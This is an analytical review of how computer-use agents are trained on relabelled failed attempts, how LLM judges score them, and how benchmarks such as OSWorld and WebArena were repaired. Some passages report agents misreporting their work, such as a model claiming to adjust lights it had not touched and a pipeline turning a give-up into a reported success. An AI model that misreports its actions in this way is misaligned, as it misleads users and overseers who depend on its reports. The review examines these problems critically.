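When tasks are written in words, it is harder to choose a new task that matches the agent's actions, and harder to check the match. Suppose an agent has renamed slide 4 "Future Trends". "Rename slide 4 to Future Trends" and "Give one of the slides a name" both fit, but an agent would learn different links between words and actions from them. If the agent only opened two menus and closed them again, there may be no fitting instruction that a user would ever give. Checking the match usually requires a model to judge whether the record of what the agent did satisfies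 the new instruction.

### One booking, two new requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Leeds to Lisbon on 12 May. The site lists a 07:10 flight for £142, an 11:35 flight for £96 and an 18:20 flight for £118. The agent picks the first one listed, fills in the passenger's details and pays. Two new requests would both match the record:

- "Book the 07:10 flight from Leeds to Lisbon on 12 May." This teaches the agent to search for a route and date, find the flight with the stated time, and complete the booking.
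- "Book the earliest flight from Leeds to Lisbon on 12 May." This teaches the same booking steps, but also that the way to find the earliest flight is to click the top result.

The second lesson works on this site only because the site sorts flights by departure time. The agent never compared the times, so on a site that sorts by price it would book the wrong flight. Worse, the lesson reinforces the habit that made the original attempt fail, which was taking the top result without looking further. The first request is better, although neither shows the agent how to compare prices.

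A pipeline can also keep only the first part of a record. *SE-GA* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this for phone agents when the first part of a failed attempt achieved a smaller goal, such as opening the right app before a search went wrong. The flight record could end at the list of results, with the request "Find flights from Leeds to Lisbon on 12 May." This removes the bad choice, but also the payment steps that the agent got right. The trained SE-GA agent completed 39.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 25.5% for its base model, but the main ablation removes the whole training procedure, so it can't isolate the effect of relabelling.

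### A pipeline for language

*OS-Genesis*, described earlier, writes tasks from exploratory clicks. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, instead starts from attempts that failed at a specific request, and processes each one in four steps:

1. The pipeline classifies the failure. It discards attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations, and attempts that produced nothing usable.
2. A language model summarises what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
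3. The model writes a new request that the record satisfies and rates its own confidence. The request must sound natural and be about as complex as the old one.
4. A second model, from a different developer, compares the new request with the full record and should accept it only if the record supports every claim. After a rejection, the first model can try again, up to three attempts in all.

The prompt for the third step shows the model the failed request as a guide to style but forbids the model to reuse or mention that request. Without this rule, the model could write "Look for the cheapest flight, but book the first one", which matches the record but is not a request anyone would make. The rule also keeps the failed request out of the new demonstration, though the pipeline uses that request elsewhere as a counterexample.

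If no request passes both models, the pipeline can keep one based on the first model's rating alone, even if that rating is slightly below the usual threshold.

Three doctoral students checked a sample of the accepted requests against the records. They judged 133 of 137 (97.1%) correct and complete for web tasks, and 96.0% of 132 for ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to software functions. When only the first model did the checking, the figure for web tasks was 94.1%. The web sample is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 7%. The students judged only whether the record fulfilled the new request, so both flight requests above would probably have counted as correct.

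One of the published examples is wrong, as its own figures show. The agent had to list a user's open issues on a software project, limited to those not updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates and got eight. It then reported eight open issues, all recently updated, and no stale ones, although the other three were the correct answer. The pipeline concluded that no stale issues existed and changed the request to "List all open issues assigned to me", with labels and dates. Both models accepted this confidently, even though the agent's final summary counts only eight of the 11 issues. A model trained on this record may learn to leave out items it was asked to list.

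### How much did the new requests help?

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts by GPT-3.5-turbo at 612 WebArena tasks. The pipeline accepted new requests for 2,144 of the failures. The models trained on this data then attempted 200 other WebArena tasks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

| Training data | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
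| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures relabelled with random requests | 20.4% |
| Full method without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Full method without preference pairs | 24.0% |
| Full method | 26.5% |

The full method beat training on successes alone by 8.7 points, and by 7.6 to 8.4 points for three other models. Training with random requests gained 2.6 points, so about 30% of the improvement may come from seeing more sequences of actions on these websites, whatever the request. The rest is evidence that accurate requests matter. The figures aren't entirely reliable, because the untrained model's 8.2% would be 16.4 tasks out of 200, and Ding lists the test as having no variation between runs, which should make the count a whole number.

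The preference pairs partly make up for losing the original goal. Each pair matches the same actions with two requests, and training makes those actions more likely after the new request than after the original. In the flight example, the model would learn to book the 07:10 flight when a user asks for it and to avoid booking it when a user asks for the cheapest. But the pairs would still include no example of an agent finding the cheapest flight.

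These agents worked from text, and Ding leaves screenshots to future work. Relabelling all 3,000 failures cost $2.98, so a developer of screen-based agents could try it cheaply, though processing screenshots would cost more.

### Running the new task

A relabelled record shows what the agent did while pursuing another goal. Giving the agent the new request and starting again produces a record of the agent acting on that request, and also tests whether the request makes sense. However, this requires a new attempt, which relabelling was meant to avoid.

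An early example, *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), starts with undirected exploration. A language model describes the actions as an instruction, and an agent tries to follow it. If the new actions don't match the instruction, the model writes another instruction for them, and the agent tries again. This continues until a filter accepts the pair of instruction and actions, for up to five rounds. The agent's prompt later includes relevant accepted pairs as examples, and the agent's weights stay the same.

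On ten difficult types of MiniWoB++ task, the agent's average score rose from 46.8 without examples to 53.0 with examples labelled once, and to 61.0 with examples labelled over repeated rounds. The filter still let through some demonstrations that didn't achieve their instructions, and the score rose by another seven points when the researchers removed them.

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, apply the idea to desktop software. Their agent attempts 20 training tasks. For about ten of the failures, a language model summarises the attempt and writes a task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. The agent then tries the new task from the start, and about half of these attempts pass. A failed re-run doesn't prove that the new task was wrong, because the agent may act differently the second time. Still, the low pass rate is a reason to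 be cautious about rewritten tasks that haven't been re-run.

The system turns all the attempts into written notes, which the agent looks up during later tasks. The same behaviour can produce a warning if the attempt failed and a recipe if it passed, so relabelling adds advice on what to do. The researchers tested the notes on OSWorld-Verified with two versions of the agent, one using OpenAI's o3 and the other GPT-5.2.

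| Notes available to the agent | With o3 | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| From the original attempts | 56.8% | 65.8% |
| From original and relabelled attempts | 61.7% | 68.3% |

Relabelling added 4.9 and 2.5 points, or about 17 and 9 of the 349 test tasks, which is a surprisingly large gain from ten re-runs. But the version with relabelling also learned from 50% more attempts, and ten more attempts at ordinary tasks might have helped too. The study didn't test that, so it gives stronger evidence that the whole procedure helps than that the new instructions do.

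### One new instruction for a whole group

The methods so far use relabelled records as examples to imitate or as material for notes. Group-based reinforcement learning scores each attempt against others at the same task, so the attempts in a group must still share a task after relabelling. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots by choosing one new instruction for the whole group.

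Suppose eight attempts at booking the cheapest flight all fail. If the instruction for each attempt were rewritten to match what the agent did, all eight would earn a reward of 1, which gives no more learning signal than eight zeros. Even if a judge gave some attempts a lower reward, the differences might only reflect that some instructions were easier than others.

Now suppose three of the eight attempts booked the 07:10 flight. Under the shared instruction "Book the 07:10 flight", those three score 1 and the other five score 0. The group has a learning signal again, and the comparison is fair because all eight attempts are scored against the same instruction.

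The robot system picks one failed attempt at random from a group with a low average reward. A model takes the video and a list of the objects in the scene and writes an instruction for what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object. The model then judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and an "unsure" answer earns half credit. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer made the method less effective.

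The robot chose its actions under the original instruction, so the update also has to correct for the change. The exact correction multiplies the following ratio over every step up to the current one:

(probability of the action under the new instruction) / (probability under the original instruction)

Over a long attempt, this product shrinks to almost zero. Its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹², too small for the robot to learn anything from the attempt. The researchers therefore use only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This approximation is slightly biased, but it worked, while the exact correction did worse than training without relabelling.

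A real robot arm had to put a green container in a bowl. At first, it often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was, and it never succeeded. After 160 training attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% without. In simulated tasks, relabelling reached the ordinary method's best level after 6 training steps instead of about 30.

The new instructions had to match the robot's actions. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, the trained robot succeeded 94% of the time, but it never succeeded when the researchers swapped the new instructions between groups and kept the rewards the same. Random rewards also helped very little. Variation in the rewards alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

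Rewriting the task may be less reliable for desktop agents than for robots. A video usually shows whether a robot has put tape in a bowl, but a few screenshots may not show whether an agent has saved a file. The agent's failures also have to differ from one another. If the agent books the 07:10 flight in all eight attempts, no instruction about which flight to book can distinguish the attempts.

### Does relabelling only teach what the agent already does?

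The main objection is that relabelling takes its tasks from the agent's own behaviour. In a simplified form of an equation from Murty and colleagues, the chance of getting a particular new request is

P(request) = sum over all attempts of P(attempt) × P(request given that attempt)

If the agent never compares prices, attempts that include a price comparison have zero probability. Changing how the model writes requests affects only which requests are paired with the attempts, so it can't produce a demonstration of comparing prices. An agent that always takes the top result will produce many records of doing so, along with many requests that accurately describe them.

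Filters remove false or pointless requests, but they don't answer this objection because they can't add behaviour that is missing from the records. Ding reports that 2,144 relabelled requests covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for 500 requests from successful attempts, but a larger set would usually cover more types anyway. The comparison also shows only that relabelling adds variety to the successes, while the objection is about what it loses from the original tasks.

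Re-execution gives a better match between request and actions, but the range of tasks can stay narrow. In the flight-booking part of MiniWoB++, all of BAGEL's demonstrations were for flights in December, even after repeated attempts, while the dates in the test tasks were more evenly spread. Examples for an email program were also skewed toward starring messages. The agent's score on flight booking still rose from 5% to 15%, so narrow examples can be useful.

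**Mixing in the original tasks** is a stronger reply. Andrychowicz and colleagues always kept the original goal alongside the new ones. They got their best results with four or eight relabelled copies of each original step, so relabelled data could make up 80% to 89% of the mix. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the original data remained. Relabelling also helped the robot reach its goal when only one goal mattered.

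In the microwave task, for example, the robot at first often handled a mug instead of closing the door, and some of the new instructions rewarded it for putting the mug inside. But it also kept training on the original instruction, under which handling the mug earned nothing. By the end, it no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave. In a separate comparison on other simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier method that only imitates relabelled attempts. It reached 1.5% success, compared with 22.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.1% for their own method. The adapted method may not have performed at its best, but the gap is large enough that imitation alone looks risky.

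Another reply is to choose which new instructions the agent practises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, have a model write several instructions for each attempt in Craftax, a survival game. These go into a pool from which the agent draws its later tasks, with priority given to instructions with a medium average reward, then to those the agent fails, and last to those it has mastered. This steers practice away from existing habits, although the model still bases every instruction on something the agent appeared to do. The researchers also add instructions generated by fixed rules, because the model's are sometimes wrong or misleading.

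How much the objection matters depends on why the agent fails. If it can't search for a route or complete a payment form, relabelled bookings give it practice at those steps, which may be enough for it to reach the cheapest flight by itself. If it can do both but doesn't compare prices, more bookings of the 07:10 flight won't help. It needs a demonstration from another agent or enough attempts at the original task to find the cheapest flight by chance.

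Relabelling probably helps most while an agent is weak. Ding repeated the procedure with new failures from the improved model, and success rose from 26.5% after the first round to 27.9% after the second and 28.2% after the third. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Xu and colleagues got better results by relabelling only groups with an average reward below 0.8 than by relabelling every group.

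## Can a pipeline tell a hard task from a broken one?

A pipeline usually can't tell a hard task from a broken one by the task's success rate. When all eight attempts fail, the agent may be too weak, the task may be impossible, or the judge may be rejecting good work. Suppose the task is to rename slide 5 to "Future Trends" and every attempt fails. The agent may keep typing the name into the title box, or the deck may have only four slides. Or the agent may rename the slide correctly every time, but the judge works from screenshots and finds no sign of the new name because it doesn't appear on the slide itself.

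| Why every attempt fails | What would help | What happens if the loop writes an easier task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't find the slide's properties | An easier task, or advice | The agent may learn the missing skill |
| The deck has no slide 5 | Correcting or dropping the task | The agent prepares for a task that nobody can do |
| The judge can't see the new name | Correcting the check | The agent practises something it can already do |

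ACuRL always responds as if the agent were too weak, because its prompt has no instruction for handling a faulty task. Discarding every task that nobody has solved is the opposite mistake. It loses some hard but valid tasks, as happened with Trace2World's outside solver.

### How CUAJudge reaches a verdict

In ACuRL, both the training rewards and the success rates come from CUAJudge, which Xue and colleagues built by extending WebJudge, their earlier judge for websites. It works in four steps:

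1. A language model turns the instruction into a list of key requirements.
2. A small model rates the screenshots from the attempt, and the judge keeps only the informative ones.
3. A larger model compares the first screen with the last and notes what changed.
4. The same model checks each requirement, citing a screenshot or action as evidence, and passes the attempt only if it meets them all.

The judge also fails an attempt that makes any unnecessary change or gets stuck in a loop. Another rule could make it reject good work. When a task contains a word such as "cheapest", the prompt tells the judge to check that the agent applied this condition with a filter or sort function. Suppose the task is to bold the cheapest item in the three-row cost table. An agent that reads the three prices and bolds lunch has done what the user wanted, but a judge that follows the rule literally would fail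 it. It would fail every similar attempt too, and these failures would lead the task generator to produce easier tasks.

The judge agreed with people on 93.7% of 288 attempts from ACuRL's training, 48 from each of the six programs. Agreement was 96.6% in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.6% in the third. On 1,444 recorded attempts at OSWorld tasks by four other agents, it agreed with the benchmark's scripts 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for WebJudge. When the judge did not compare the first and last screens, agreement fell to 86.0%, mainly because it recognised fewer successes. For example, the share of successes it recognised for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 86.4% to 76.1%.

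### Why rare successes are harder to trust

When an agent rarely succeeds, a judge can make serious errors and still agree with the scripts on most attempts. The judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 89.4% of attempts by OpenAI's o3, more than for any of the other three agents. But its precision, the share of the attempts it passed that had succeeded, was only 42.1%. The published figures imply that o3 succeeded in 32 of about 360 attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the scripts about 91% of the time. The actual judge passed 38 attempts, and only 16 of those had succeeded.

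Precision depends on the true success rate s as well as on the judge. If r is the share of successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

precision = r·s / (r·s + f·(1 − s))

The published precision, recall and agreement are enough to work out s and f for each agent.

| Agent | True success rate (s) | Successes recognised (r) | Failures passed (f) | Precision |
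|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 85% | 13% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 86% | 13% | 75% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 19% | 71% | 9% | 66% |
| o3 | 9% | 50% | 7% | 42% |

The judge passed a smaller share of o3's failures than of any other agent's. The judge's precision was still lowest for o3, because o3 failed so often. If o3 had succeeded as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same values of r and f would have given a precision of 84%.

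The check against human judgments was easier because successes were common in the sample. The figures imply that about 54% of the attempts had succeeded, and that the judge accepted about 94% of the successes and about 6% of the failures. Its precision was 94.5%. On tasks that the agent completes only 5% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 44%. The successes recorded in the loop are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where evidence that the task can be completed matters most.

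### What judge errors do to the success rate

The success rate that the pipeline observes is a mixture of recognised successes and wrongly passed failures:

observed rate = r·s + f·(1 − s)

If a judge recognises 90% of successes and passes 10% of failures, a task with a true success rate of 25% appears to have a rate of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30, and one with a true rate of 75% appears to have a rate of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. ACuRL uses these two values as its thresholds, so with this judge the loop would on average treat tasks with true success rates between 25% and 75% as medium. This shift hardly matters, because measuring a rate from only eight attempts introduces much larger errors.

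The effect on impossible tasks is more serious. Their true rate is zero, but this judge would give them an average rate of 10%. The chance that it passes at least one of eight attempts is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

At the false-pass rate implied by the human check, about 6.4%, the chance is still 41%. When this happens, the agent seems from the group's results to have just managed a very hard task, and the update strongly reinforces whatever it did in that attempt.

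The harm this does depends on how many such tasks there are. At the rate in ACuRL's audit, a round has about 14 invalid tasks, and the agent makes about 530 training attempts at them. If all 14 were impossible, the judge would wrongly pass about 34 of those attempts, against roughly 5,000 real successes in the whole round. A few impossible tasks are therefore unlikely to ruin training, though a weaker judge or a larger share of bad tasks could.

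These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misreads a task may make the same mistake every time, as with the rule about "cheapest". In that case r is close to zero for that task, and a skilled agent appears to fail completely. Running more attempts reduces random error but does not correct a repeated mistake.

### How much repeated failure can tell

Even with a perfect judge, eight failures don't show that a task is impossible. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 66% of the time. Suppose a round has 14 impossible tasks and 60 possible ones with a 5% success rate. The agent would fail every attempt at about 40 of the 60, so a pipeline that discarded all tasks with no successes would discard about three hard tasks for every impossible one.

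Success varies a lot between runs, even for strong agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Removing the randomness in how the model chooses its words made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less consistent.

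Some of the agents' failures came from the tasks themselves. The researchers rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checking scripts required, while trying not to make the tasks trivial. The GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, eliminating about a quarter of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 70.2% to 73.1%, as did Kimi 2.5, from 50.8% to 55.5%. Part of the improvement may come from extra help in the new wording, but unclear instructions can evidently make an agent look less capable than it is.

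The GPT-5 agent reached 64.5% when the researchers allowed it up to five retries but told it only that it had failed, which was less than it achieved in a single attempt with the clarified instructions. It reached 73.0% when a simulated user explained what was missing after each failure. These results also make the figures for CUAJudge harder to interpret, because some attempts that it passed but the OSWorld scripts rejected may have followed a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

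### Checking the task separately

If failures can't identify broken tasks, a pipeline needs other evidence. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026), a survey mainly about robots, recommends checking whether a task is valid separately from whether the agent can learn it. A task is valid if the pipeline can build its starting scene, the goal is reachable, and the check measures that goal. The pipeline can test most of this before any training, but it needs the agent's record over repeated attempts to judge whether the task is learnable.

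The survey reports that OMNI-EPIC, a system that invents simulated tasks for robots, can't distinguish tasks that are impossible in its environment from tasks the robot hasn't learned yet, and stores both in the same archive. It also reports that in RoboGen, another task generator, 19 of 155 tasks fail because of errors in the scene or the reward. More practice or a simpler version of the same scene would not correct these errors.

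Having a script carry out a task is one useful test of whether the task is valid. GenSim, which generates tasks for robot arms, accepts a new task only if its code runs, a scripted demonstration completes it, a robot trained on it succeeds at least occasionally, and a person has reviewed it. The automatic tests can still pass a task whose instruction doesn't match what the robot has to do. In a similar desktop task, the instruction might ask for slide 5 while both the demonstration and the check use slide 4.

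**CUA-Gym** (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of such a mismatch by using different models to create the task's states and write its check. One language model, the Generator, writes two scripts that create the initial state and a correct finished state on separate virtual machines. Another model, the Discriminator, writes the check using the instruction and the two resulting states, but can't read the Generator's scripts. The models revise their work until the check distinguishes the finished state from the initial one and meets the pipeline's other conditions.

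Writing the finishing script and the check separately matters because a model that writes both tends to check whether its own steps were followed. To add the "Total" row, the script might type "£515" into the last cell as plain text. The same model's check might then compare the whole file with the script's output and fail an agent that entered the same value in bold. A model that doesn't know how the row was added is more likely to check only the row, the label and the value.

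A script can edit a file in ways the program's menus don't allow, so an agent using mouse and keyboard may not be able to reach a finished state that a script produced. The pipeline therefore uses several model votes to assess each task for clarity and feasibility, among other things, and then has a stronger model attempt it. This removes ambiguous and impossible tasks that the first stage missed, but presumably also some that are merely too hard for the stronger model.

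Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a much larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. Scores rose steadily during training, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the checks are reliable. But they didn't train an agent on tasks whose scripts and checks came from the same model, so they haven't measured the benefit of separating the two. The checks also examine only the final state. An agent that deletes the whole cost table and rebuilds it with the new row gets the same reward as one that just adds the row.

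*MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system for phone-app agents, judges the task separately from the agent. An agent first explores an app by pursuing goals. Before writing new tasks, the task generator assesses whether each goal is something a user might reasonably want to do in the app and whether the agent completed it. Failure to complete a goal doesn't imply that the goal was unreasonable. After each training attempt, a judge again decides separately whether the agent succeeded and whether the task is feasible, and it lists any barriers.

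The agent makes four attempts at each task, and the judge gives it a hint after a failure. In one case, the agent had added a recording's new name to the end of the old one. The judge told it to clear the text field first, and the next attempt succeeded. On 200 generated tasks, the agent succeeded at least once on 52% without hints and on 77% with them. According to the judge, then, at least 50 tasks that would have looked impossible after four attempts without hints were possible. The judge may have passed some failed attempts by mistake, but this can't easily explain the difference, because the agent had the same number of attempts with and without hints. Giving a hint is an easy way to test whether a failed task is hard or broken, although a task that still fails may be either.

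The published rules for selecting training data don't seem to use the verdict on feasibility. They drop tasks that the agent always completes and keep those it always fails. From the failed tasks, the agent learns only the individual steps that the judge considered reasonable. Keeping these tasks left the trained agent's score on AndroidWorld unchanged at 48.3%. On a second phone benchmark, the agent completed 15 of 117 tasks when they were kept and 12 when they weren't. That difference is too small to show that failed tasks help, but they did no obvious harm.

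The same study gives some evidence that training can tolerate an imperfect judge. Its stronger judge agreed with reference labels on 89.75% of attempts, while a judge built entirely on an eight-billion-parameter open model agreed on 77.00%. The smaller judge's published figures imply that it passed about 30% of failed attempts. Yet the agents trained with the two judges each completed 52 of 116 AndroidWorld tasks on the first try, up from 47 before training. These agents were rewarded for matching selected steps, so a wrong verdict on a whole attempt affected them only indirectly. In ACuRL the verdict is the reward, so false passes should do more damage. Wang and colleagues cite ZeroGUI, an earlier system with model-based rewards, in which false passes made training unstable.

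### Changing the software to fit the task

A developer who controls the software can repair an impossible task by adding the missing feature. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, tested this on 52 small web applications written by language models. GPT-5 proposed 30 tasks for each application, and people removed poor ones. For each task, a verifier, also based on GPT-5, read the application's code and decided whether the task was possible. The verifier wrote a check for each possible task, while impossible tasks went back to the model that had designed the application, as evidence of missing features.

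Besides the list of impossible tasks, the designer could receive a summary of how a computer-use agent did on the possible ones. When GPT-5 was the designer, the share of possible tasks rose from 67.9% to 81.5% with both kinds of feedback but fell to 60.5% with the list alone. Most of the loss was in promotional web pages, where the share dropped from 53.0% to 19.7%, perhaps because the revisions removed features that other tasks needed. Two weaker designers did better with the list alone than with both kinds of feedback, so neither option was best for every designer.

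When GPT-5 was the designer, making tasks possible raised the agent's success rate only from 24.5% to 26.0%. After the revisions, the verifier labeled 18.5% of the tasks impossible, and the agent failed another 55.5% that the verifier labeled possible. If those labels were right, the agent's weakness was a much bigger problem than missing features. But the verifier based its labels on reading code, and it's possible that nobody had completed the tasks the agent failed.

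It isn't always clear whether the software or the task should change. In one application, a virtual theatre for weather reports, the task required the curtain to open as soon as the page loaded, but the user had to press a button to open it. Either behaviour is reasonable. If other people maintain the software, as with LibreOffice, the pipeline has to change the task regardless.

### Learning to say that a request is impossible

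Real users sometimes ask for things that can't be done, and an agent never practises telling them so if its training pipeline repairs or discards every impossible task. Some pipelines may even train agents to do the opposite. SynthAgent's cleaning step, for example, can replace an agent's decision to give up with a report of success.

Computer-use agents can pursue a goal without considering whether it makes sense. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of this behavior, gives two examples. When asked to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the results by date and kept scrolling, although YouTube dates from 2005. A smaller model accepted a request to set an air conditioner to 160°F and also reported adjusting the lights, which it had not done.

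A developer can prompt an agent to attempt a task before calling it impossible. *CURA* (2026) does this in its planning prompt, which states that some tasks may need files, features or hardware that don't exist. If the computer-use agent suspects this, it should give the reason before it starts, but still plan its best effort. It should report the task as impossible only if the attempt confirms the suspicion. This keeps the agent from giving up too early on hard tasks, but wastes some steps on impossible ones.

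MobileForge comes closer to training agents to recognise impossible tasks. Its judge counts an attempt at such a task as a success if the agent correctly identifies the problem and tells the user. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether it made the agent better at recognising impossible requests. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a computer-use agent trained with impossible tasks to one trained without them, so it is unknown how much an agent loses when every impossible task is repaired.

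Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible could teach them to give up on hard tasks. Suppose an agent completes a hard but possible task in 10% of its attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 15% of its claims that the task is impossible. The agent would earn more reward by giving up. The pipeline therefore needs tasks that are known in advance to be impossible, instead of relying on a judge to decide after a failure.

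*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make impossible tasks for agents that call software functions. Several agents first complete an ordinary task. The pipeline then removes the functions that every successful attempt used, which should make the task impossible unless there is a route that none of the agents found. The study uses these tasks for testing, but a desktop pipeline could use similar ones for training. For example, it could give the agent the same request to rename slide 5, once with a ten-slide deck and once with a four-slide deck. The agent would earn a reward for renaming the slide in the first deck and for reporting that slide 5 doesn't exist in the second, so it would have to look at the deck before deciding.

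## What do test scores mean when the test was rewritten after attempts?

Developers rewrite test tasks as well as training tasks, usually to repair ones that agents failed unfairly. The new scores are more accurate but not directly comparable with the old ones. Some researchers instead keep rewriting a task until an agent does something unsafe. This is a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but the rate they measure depends on how many tries they allow, so it is poor evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

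### Repairs to OSWorld

XLANG Lab, the group that maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its first release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months on the repairs.

Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed or started to block automated visitors. In others, the check rejected good work. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The lab decided that an agent could double-space the empty line or leave it alone. The lab had labelled a task involving the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, so the correct response was to say it couldn't be done, but agents found extensions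 that could do it.

A maintainer can repair a task like this by accepting the new solution or by adding a restriction that makes the original answer correct. To keep scores comparable, XLANG Lab mostly changed only the checks, but it also added restrictions such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions. An agent that installs an extension would then fail, even though it would have satisfied the user who wrote the original request.

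The research organisation Epoch AI, which later reviewed the benchmark, found however that the July 2025 update had affected most of the instructions, and that the lab had changed about 10% again since then. Many of the edits may have been minor, but Epoch AI warns that repairs can make agents seem to improve over time when they haven't. Suppose 30 of OSWorld's 361 usable tasks were impossible and a repair made them possible. An agent that completes 70% of possible tasks would complete 21 more, raising its score by almost six percentage points without any change to the agent.

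Comparisons with people have the same problem. XLANG Lab reran the leading agents on the repaired tasks, and the best one scored 60.76%. The lab described this as 84.4% of human ability, based on the 72% that students had scored in the original study. But the students had worked on the unrepaired tasks, and faults in the benchmark probably caused some of their failures. People would presumably score higher on the repaired tasks, so the agent's score would be a smaller percentage of theirs.

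### How many faults remained?

One Epoch AI reviewer went through every OSWorld task, and another checked a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires the pick-up and return times to be noon. In another, the user can't work with a spreadsheet because its cells are too large. The check passes any agent that zooms out, even if the cells become too small to read.

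The reviewers didn't always agree on what counts as an error. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer found the task too ambiguous, while the other thought the intended meaning was clear enough. An estimate of 10% therefore depends partly on how much guessing a reviewer expects of an agent.

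*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 failures from three agents' public runs on OSWorld-Verified. In eight, the agent had done the task correctly, and in two, the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. These ten wrong verdicts made up 17.5% of the failures examined, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%.

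These faults matter more as agents improve. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the lab's paper on a harder successor. That leaves about 60 failed tasks. If 10% of the benchmark were still faulty, those 36 tasks could account for more than half of the failures. Faults probably cause fewer failures than that, because some faulty checks are too lenient and the lab has kept making repairs. Even so, a difference of two or three points between the best agents may have little to do with how well they use a computer.

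### Repairs to WebArena

The software company ServiceNow maintains a repaired version of WebArena. *WebArena Verified* reports that the developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified instructions, replaced loose text matching, and began checking the requests that the agent's browser sent to the website. For the one agent they tested, these changes reduced the number of attempts wrongly marked as failures by about 11%.

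One original task asks for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. Agents wrote the addresses in different styles, which made them hard to grade. ServiceNow's documentation describes a new version in which the agent must give each airport's name, state and zip code in separate fields. This is easier to grade, but it also requires less information, because the agent no longer needs the street address. ServiceNow's example of an old-style answer names only one airport, while the new answer names two, so format wasn't the only problem with the old answer.

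Repairs can also lower scores. If a task requires the agent to report some data but the agent only opens the right page, the original check would pass the attempt and the new one fails it, according to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*. After Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) standardised the tasks and rules of another web benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager*, OpenAI's Operator agent scored 68.6%, compared with an earlier reported score of 87%. Some of the gap may be due to changes in the live websites rather than the repairs.

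Sometimes an agent's own developers repair the test. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks and changed the grading before reporting its agent's score. The new grading was more forgiving about small differences in wording but stricter about answers that merely contained the right text, so it might have lowered the score as easily as raised it. Even if every correction was right, the score isn't comparable with that of an agent tested on the original tasks. XLANG Lab complains that private changes of this kind have made OSWorld scores harder to compare, and that some groups modify tasks to get higher scores.

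### Changing the instruction or the check

The ScienceBoard case mentioned earlier shows how each kind of repair affects a score. Suppose the task is to calculate sin(0.5)² in KAlgebra and report the value. The agent gives the right number, "The result is 0.2298", but fails because the check expects an answer that starts with "ANS:".

The official fix adds formatting directions to the instruction, so the check stays exact and takes little compute, and two people who run it on the same answer will get the same result. But if an agent calculates correctly but often forgets the prefix, its score will understate its ability to use KAlgebra.

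Xue and colleagues didn't want to give the agent extra guidance, because OSWorld gives agents only the task description. For the affected tasks, they had GPT-5-mini compare the agent's answer with the correct one. They inspected some of its judgements and found them consistently accurate. This brings the score closer to what a user would care about, but GPT-5-mini has to make decisions that the original check didn't require, such as whether 0.23 is close enough to 0.2298.

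The effect on ACuRL's reported improvement is probably small, because the same grading applies before and after training. Comparisons with other systems are less reliable. KAlgebra has only 31 test tasks, so one disputed answer changes the score by about three points. A single formatting mistake could reverse SEAgent's one-point lead over ACuRL on these tasks.

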